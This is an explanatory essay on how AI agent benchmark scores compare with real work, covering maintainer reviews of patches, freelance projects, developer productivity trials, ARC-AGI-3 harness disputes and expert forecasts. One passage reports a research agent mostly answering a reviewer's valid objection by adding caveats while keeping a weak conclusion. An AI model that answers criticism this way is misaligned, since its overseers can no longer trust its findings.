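The smallest step from a benchmark towards real work is to keep the tasks but replace the tests with human reviewers. In a March study, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, review 296 patches by AI agents. They were for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and said whether they would merge it (add it to the project's main code) or ask for changes.

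Project maintainers would have merged only about half of the models' patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the problems, but the maintainers would have merged their work on about 21 percent. To measure strictness, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68 percent of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which raised the average to a little over 30 percent.

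Many of the rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. The result barely changed when METR also counted patches that the maintainers thought were more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable.

METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, without the chance human contributors get to revise their work after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It found an exception on only one of the 27 problems it checked, but Aggarwal and Hu's audit suggests that overly strict tests are more common than that. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so current agents may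 do better.

### Freelance projects with a paying client

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 paid projects from freelancers on the freelancing site Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one project, the client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut.

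Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard. At launch, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent, or six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects. The Decoder reported its score as 16.1 percent, a difference of less than one project. Claude Opus 4.8, which had passed 83.5 percent of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified, scored 8.3 percent.

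Part of the rise may come from changes in how the models were run rather than from better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new harness in which a second agent criticises the first agent's work and the first agent revises it. The spending limit also went up, from $30 per project to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improves results but doesn't report scores without it.

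Task length doesn't explain the low scores here. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models did no worse on the longer ones. The agents still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish some digital art and programming jobs in minutes when a person would need hours. With at most 38 successes per model, a moderate decline with length would be hard to detect, but the results don't show the steep decline that METR finds in programming. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to freelance work in general.

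The projects also show how easily an automatic judge can inflate a score. The Center for AI Safety built a judge from a leading model and adjusted it until it accepted about 3 percent of earlier models' work, as people had. It then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.3 percent and 8.3 percent. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model. To notice the malformed model, a judge has to open the file in the right program, which is the kind of work agents are still bad at. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track relative progress.

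Even a high score on this index wouldn't mean that agents could replace freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The index leaves out projects that require direct contact with a client, so it doesn't test whether an agent can work out what a client with a vague request wants. The index may also understate how useful agents are, because a draft that falls short of professional quality can still save a professional several hours.

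### Two research questions without a known answer

A freelance brief describes the finished product, but part of a researcher's job is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One is about the personas that language models adopt. The other is about how to detect when new data differs too much from the old for a model that analyses tables to remain reliable.

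Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented graphics processors for each of two questions. For each, it had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing servers and typeset their papers. People fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but did none of the research. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

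The agents failed because they accepted weak evidence too early. In the second project, the agent tried six statistics of its own design and, when none worked well, concluded that looking inside the model offered no advantage. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A reviewing agent that the main agent could consult had raised nearly the same objection, but the main agent mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but committed to a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

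Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness had similar problems, and both papers Opus 4.8 wrote broke the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them whatever their content. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much AI development depends on open-ended questions like these. Agents have already beaten experts at some research tasks where the goal is to improve a number that a program can measure.

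### Experienced developers with and without AI

In all these studies, the agent worked largely alone, but in ordinary jobs it usually works with someone who knows the subject. METR tested this arrangement in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 40 percent), although the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

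The best models at the time could already fix 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests its maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, because code that passes the tests may still need a lot more work from a developer. The trial covered developers who knew their projects well, so it doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general.

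The tools have improved a lot since then, but the follow-up trial couldn't measure how much. METR (2026) estimates that developers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

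*METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on the trials, explains that the true gain is probably larger because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. If AI halved the time some developers needed and did nothing for the rest, and those who benefited refused to take part, the trial would find no effect. METR thinks AI from late 2025 probably did speed up open-source developers, but it can't tell by how much, so it is redesigning the study.

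### A company that set out to double its output

Company records avoid this problem, because nobody has to give up AI for the study. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

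The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. But other things changed at the company, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. To separate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then adjusted for the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those other developers went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be a 36 percent increase (1.5/1.1).

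The main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent at April 2026 levels of use. About 12 percentage points of this came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Depending on the statistical method, estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14 to 42 percent, and the lower ones aren't clearly different from zero.

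The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose along with the total. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of code reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers covered about 84 percent by the end. A pull request merged in 2026 had therefore often passed a less demanding check than one merged in 2024.

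The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This measure could still miss defects that appear later, or code that is harder to maintain. The researchers also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, since it had many new projects and put no limit on AI spending. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12 percent and not statistically significant.

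At this company, AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The company's developers could direct and correct the agents before submitting anything, and its reviewers may have been less strict. The data don't show how much each contributed to the difference.

### From code written to software used

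More pull requests are useful only if they lead to better products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all the available tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

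| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company would think AI had transformed its productivity if it counted lines of code, but would see a 30 percent gain if it counted releases. Comparing the 180 percent rise in commits with the 30 percent rise in releases is slightly unfair to AI, though. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for unattended agents, because these agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than the rise in releases.

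Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a simple case in which both matter equally, this gives

output = [½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3)]^(−1/3).

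If the amount of code and the time people spend on the later stages both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Increasing the code tenfold raises output by 26 percent, and adding more beyond that has no noticeable effect. Better code-writing agents therefore make little difference unless people spend more time on the later stages or AI takes over some of that work.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

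### How agents succeed at work they would fail alone

Agents can also do better at real work than a low benchmark score suggests. With one engineer supervising, agents ported the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. This would have been hard to predict from OSWorld 2.0 alone, where the best agents complete fewer than half of the 1.6-hour tasks.

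The pace was about 48,700 lines a day. Reading that much at one line per second would take more than 13 hours, so the engineer can't have checked every line and must have relied heavily on automatic checks. These work well for a port because the old program already defines what the new one should do. An agent can run both on the same input, compare the results and keep correcting the new version. Seeing the tests in advance gave Gemini 3 Pro a similar advantage on FeatureBench.

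A good automatic test also makes an unreliable agent more useful, because a user can run the agent several times and keep an attempt that passes. Neither of the research projects that Kirgis and colleagues assigned had such a test. The agents could see that their reviewers were dissatisfied, but no program could identify which experiment would settle the question.

A supervisor can also stop errors from spreading. Suppose a project has ten stages and an agent gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It would complete 11 percent of these projects alone. If a person checks every stage and repairs three-quarters of the failures, each stage succeeds 95 percent of the time and the completion rate rises to 60 percent. A benchmark that runs the agent unaided would record the 11 percent, even though the person may need to do only a small part of the work to reach 60 percent.

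Benchmark builders often look for tasks that agents fail, while sensible users look for tasks that agents can do. The engineer behind a successful port chose a job that suits the tools, and people hear about it because it worked. The port is good evidence that agents can do very large jobs under the right conditions, but it doesn't show how often similar attempts fail or how easy the new code will be to maintain.

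### When a 70 percent success rate saves time

Whether an agent with a 70 percent success rate is ready for a job depends on how long it takes to check its work and repair its failures. Let T be the time a person needs to do the task alone, I the time to instruct the agent, C the time to check the result and R the time to repair a failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the person notices every failure, the expected human time is

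I + C + (1 − p)R.

The agent saves time if this is less than T. Solving for p gives the break-even success rate:

p = 1 − (T − I − C)/R.

Suppose the task takes a person 60 minutes, instructing the agent takes five, and the agent succeeds 70 percent of the time.

| Situation | Checking | Repairing a failure | Expected time | Time saved | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests, failures redone from scratch | 5 min | 60 min | 28 min | 32 min | 17% |
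| A person reads the result, failures redone | 20 min | 60 min | 43 min | 17 min | 42% |
| Checking means repeating much of the work | 40 min | 60 min | 63 min | −3 min | 75% |
| Failures take a long time to untangle | 20 min | 120 min | 61 min | −1 min | 71% |
| Failures need only small corrections | 20 min | 15 min | 29.5 min | 30.5 min | None needed |

The same agent halves the work in the first row but adds to it in the third. In the last row, an agent would save time even if it never got the task completely right, because correcting its drafts would be faster than starting from scratch.

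When a failure means starting again, R equals T and the break-even success rate is (I + C)/T. At a 70 percent success rate, instructing and checking must together take less than 70 percent of the time the task would take by hand. Fable 5 has a 15.8 percent success rate on freelance projects, and the median project takes 11.5 hours by hand, so instructing and checking must take less than 1.8 hours. An agent that fails about five times out of six could still save time if someone can check its work quickly.

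Trying the agent first may still not save money. If the median project costs $200 and a client pays a freelancer to redo each failure, the agent's attempt and the check together must cost less than 15.8 percent of $200, or about $32. Fable 5's spending limit was $150.

The right value of p is the share of results the user would accept, which may be much lower than the benchmark score. If maintainers accept 57 percent of the patches that pass the tests, roughly the adjusted rate in METR's study, a test score of 70 percent corresponds to a success rate of 40 percent. In the second row of the table, the expected time rises from 43 to 61 minutes and the saving disappears. This assumes that every rejected patch needs an hour of work, but many need only tidying up.

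It also helps if failures are predictable. Suppose a user has 100 of these one-hour tasks and each check takes 20 minutes. If the user can't tell which tasks the agent will fail, the set takes about 72 hours. If the user knows which 30 it will fail and does those by hand, the set takes 59 hours, although the agent's success rate across all 100 tasks is the same.

These figures assume the person catches every failure. Suppose one failure in ten slips through and takes ten hours to fix later. The expected time in the second row then rises from 43 minutes to 59, so the agent saves less than one minute. Raising its success rate from 70 to 75 percent would save about six more minutes per task, while catching every failure would save 16.

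## How benchmark scores shape the public's view of progress

A company that uses an agent can count how many of the agent's results are acceptable. Most other people learn about agents from scores in announcements and news stories, and those scores can mislead them in three ways. When a score gets close to the human baseline, readers may think agents have mastered the skill. When scores on an old test rise slowly because they are already near the maximum, readers may think progress has slowed. And when a harder test comes out and the best agent scores 20 percent, readers may think agents don't work, even though no agent has become worse.

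### Small gains near the ceiling

Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 20 to 10 percent with one release and to 5 percent with the next. Failures halve both times, but the score rises by 10 points and then by only 5, so a chart of the scores flattens.

Whether the second improvement is worth less than the first depends on the user. Someone who corrects every failure by hand benefits less from the second release, which removes five corrections per 100 tasks, than from the first, which removed ten. But assuming that failures are independent, a user who needs ten tasks in a row to succeed gains about as much from each release.

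| Score | Failures to correct per 100 tasks | Chance that ten tasks in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 11% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% |
| 95% | 5 | 60% |

Faulty tasks make the line look even flatter. Suppose one task in ten is impossible, which is close to the share of OSWorld tasks with serious errors. Of every 100 tasks, an agent that scores 80 percent then fails 10 that it could have passed. Halving those failures twice raises its score to 85 and then 87.5 percent. A reader who doesn't know about the impossible tasks would think the agent still can't do one task in eight.

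The same gain in points can also mean different things on different tests. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below shows the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's gap to 100 percent that each gain removed.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 points | 26% |
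| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 points | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 points | 33% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 points | 86% |

Judging progress by the remaining gap to the ceiling instead of by points gained can also mislead, because so few questions remain there. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so Astra's gain there amounts to about three more correct answers, which could easily be luck. Flat scores near the ceiling are weak evidence of a slowdown and no evidence of hidden progress, so a harder test is needed to tell which is happening.

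### What 0.5 percent meant on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. An agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, while the foundation reported that humans could solve 100 percent of the games. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them wrongly suggests that people are 200 times as good as the best model.

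The human figure means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person does. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, explains that ten people tried each game and that the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The model's figure measures efficiency. For each level that an agent completes,

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²,

where the number of human actions is roughly the median among people who completed the level. The foundation caps the credit for beating that number and gives later levels more weight. An agent that completed every level of every game but took twice as many actions as people would score only 25 percent.

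The models did play badly, though. The foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the human median, so any level the agent completes earns at least 4 percent of that level's full credit. A model that scores 0.5 percent overall therefore completed at most about an eighth of the test, with later levels weighted more heavily.

An average human score would be a better comparison than 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, since its models were doing poorly, but the estimate is plausible for a test that many people didn't finish. The commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans "reliably score >90%". The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M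 to any AI that matches untrained humans* was more careful, warning that humans and machines weren't scored on the same scale, though its headline mentioned that every leading model scored below 1 percent.

Scores then rose quickly, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 reaching 30.2 percent by the end of July. Alberto had called Sol's score scandalously bad because it was far below people's scores, and scandalously good because it was about 20 times its predecessor's. He added that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year.

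### Two scores for one model on one day

On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same games, 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

In the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, so it loses its private reasoning after each move. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost for each amount of reasoning, including these three:

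| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra scored higher on the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than on the highest setting without it. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because it treats every company's models the same way. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

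OpenAI used the higher score to announce that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. In a table, it listed Astra's 99.9 percent next to 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Opus 5, both measured with the standard harness. It disclosed in a footnote that Astra's harness changed two settings, but not that the other models ran without those changes. OpenAI knew how much this could matter, because in July it had reported that the same two changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. At a press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

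ARC Prize published both scores with an explanation, wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But it also contributed to the confusion. OpenAI's announcement quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt describing Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", and the quotation doesn't mention that this result depended on the adapter. The foundation had planned to keep harnesses out of its official scores, but now reports scores with and without them. This is only a partial reversal, because its main objection was to harnesses built specifically for the games, and the adapter uses general features that any developer can turn on.

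Some journalists noticed the difference immediately. The launch-day headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gave both results, with the lower one first. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* repeated the claim of human parity without mentioning the harness. The outlet later corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which explains that the fair comparison for Sol's 7.8 percent is 62.7 percent.

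That headline goes too far the other way. Sol had scored only 38.3 percent with the same two features, and it played public games that the foundation considers easier than the private ones Astra played. The 99.9 percent score therefore required both a better model and a better harness.

An earlier story, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compared scores from different sets of games as well as different harnesses. It set Sol's 38.3 percent on the public games against Opus 5's 30.2 percent on the private ones. It also gave Sol's score without the new settings as 7.8 percent, when its score on the public games without them was 13.3 percent. Readers would have thought the settings multiplied the score by about five instead of about three.

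### Whether a near-perfect score means a solved skill

Astra has clearly mastered these puzzle games, at least with the adapter, using fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. But its other results don't show a similar leap. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, compared with 60.9 for Sol. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis found large improvements in some areas, such as avoiding invented facts, and declines in others, such as customer support for banks.

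Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the difference, since companies can generate thousands of them without seeing the private games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes signs of such training with the two earlier editions, where Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours even though the code wasn't in its instructions.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a similar doubt about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Opus 5 improved over Opus 4.8 much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, but they don't prove it, and there is no comparable evidence about Astra.

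Launch-day scores can change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra announcement. Astra's rate of invented facts on an internal test went from 4.2 to 2 percent and back. The mathematics score listed for a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8 to 78 percent and then partly recovered. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI told Forlini it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates.

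At least one score may have changed only because of a different reasoning setting. A draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which matches the adapter's result with maximum reasoning. The published score of 99.9 percent matches the adapter's result with high reasoning. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that such late changes are normal, but that companies should explain what they changed. Otherwise, a buyer can't tell whether a model improved or the company only measured it differently.

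### Headlines about agents that fail

Low scores on new tests produce the opposite kind of story. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* covered the launch of Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of professional tasks. The headline was accurate for the best agent at the time, which completed about 26 percent of the tasks. But that doesn't mean agents are useless for three-quarters of office work, because the tasks aren't a random sample of what professionals do, and an agent that did most of a task still failed it.

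Yiyou Sun, one of the benchmark's authors, told a reporter that the team built it to check predictions that AI would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The launch score is good evidence that agents hadn't yet done so, but it doesn't show what they will do by 2027. By November, the top agent was completing 45.9 percent of a revised set of tasks.

OpenAI's announcement listed Astra at 59.3 percent on the same benchmark. That was its partial score on the 147 tasks then in use, of which it completed 34.2 percent. OpenAI's table doesn't label the figure as a partial score, so a reader who remembered the PYMNTS story would think that success had more than doubled. The table does label Astra's 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 as a partial score, and that figure covers only tasks that work offline. The comparable figure is the 54.8 percent partial score from June, not the 20.6 percent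 completion rate that made the benchmark look so hard.

Coverage of everyday tasks shows the same problem. UA.News reported on ShellBench, the test of personal errands, under the headline *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. That fraction matches the failure rate of the best agent, Astra, so the other agents did worse than the headline suggests. HeadTopics reported that Astra scored 80 percent on OpenAI's own test, though that may be a partial score. A reader could conclude that Astra was unreliable or nearly ready, depending on which story they read.

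### How people interpret what they see

The claim that scores distort the public's view rests mostly on examples like these. Researchers have studied how people judge AI from its answers, but there is little direct evidence on how ordinary readers, journalists or officials understand a published benchmark score.

The closest study of users suggests that professionals are fairly cautious about benchmark scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who work with AI in research, product development and policy. The interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy often found the scores inadequate for important decisions. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high one didn't guarantee deployment. If buyers in general behave this way, low scores on a hard new benchmark could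 discourage them more than high scores on a saturated one reassure them. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this behavior is, and the public may be less cautious.

In experiments with wider groups, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024, *Human Learning about AI*) found that people assume AI finds the same things hard as they do. People treat a failure on a task that is easy for them, or a success on one that is hard for them, as strong evidence about the AI's overall performance. This suggests that a low score on ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation advertises as easy for humans, would make people too pessimistic about an agent that programs well. They would also be too optimistic about an agent that scores high on difficult mathematics but can't reliably file an expense claim.

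*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI that does well at one kind of task to do well at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People also overestimated AI's abilities relative to their own. Misjudging what an AI can do can lead to worse results in practice. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) gives an example in which one model is better than another on every question but makes more errors in use, because people misjudge which questions to give it.

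### What forecasters expected

Forecasts are a firmer record, because people commit to a number before the result is known. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who have been unusually good at predicting events).

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and noted that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

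The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader's comment on the article explains that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14 percent would be about two. With so few problems, the 95 percent confidence interval around 33 percent runs from about 9 to 57 percent. Earlier models had together solved three different problems, although none had solved more than one. The forecast was still far too low for 2030, since the best score had already passed it.

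In its April and May 2026 survey, the institute asked about METR's 80 percent time horizon for software tasks. When the survey began, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* points out, this was close to what experts and superforecasters had expected by December, and it was already above the public's forecast. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, the pace Ord used in his half-life paper, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, earlier than the median forecasts of all three groups.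 But the measurement is uncertain, and one strong model doesn't establish a trend.

People who follow AI closely enough to enter a forecasting contest did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews an earlier survey in which 413 people made predictions for 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Several of the best forecasters expected too much progress on particular tests, including SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tasks may have held scores down. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence, which covers AI, also judged in hindsight that their own 2025 forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

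Overall, the institute's panels tended to underestimate progress, but the contest's forecasters showed no such pattern. The two groups probably differed from the start. The median contestant expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030, while the institute's median expert put a similar milestone at 2050. The public predicted the slowest progress on both time-horizon questions, which counts against the idea that benchmark headlines have convinced most people that AI is advancing faster than it is. These forecasts don't show whether people overestimate what today's agents can do at work.

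### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

One way to avoid being misled by a single test is to combine many. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model one number for its capability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the scores it has collected. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. If enough models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, Epoch AI can work out how much harder the new one is and continue the scale after models reach the top score on the old one.

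In this invented example, two tests each have a slope of 0.2, and three models are each ten points more capable than the last.

| Model's capability | Easier test, difficulty 130 | Harder test, difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

Progress is steady, but someone who followed only the easier test would think it had almost stopped. The first model scores 88 percent on that test, but someone who saw only its 12 percent on the harder one might conclude that it was a poor model.

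The index still needs some tests that the best models fail. If every model scored close to 100 percent on every test, small errors in the scores would produce large changes in the estimated capability. The index also can't remove faults that many benchmarks share. A leaked set of answers or a harness that loses a model's reasoning still affects the index, although less than it affects the score on one test.

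A single number also can't show that a model is much better at mathematics than at using a desktop. Two models with the same index could suit quite different jobs, and readers could easily miss this if they expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others. A ten-point gain doesn't correspond to any particular share of jobs, and the index doesn't measure how long people need to check the work. A rising index is reasonable evidence that models are improving across many tests, but an accounts department would still have to try an agent on its own expense claims.
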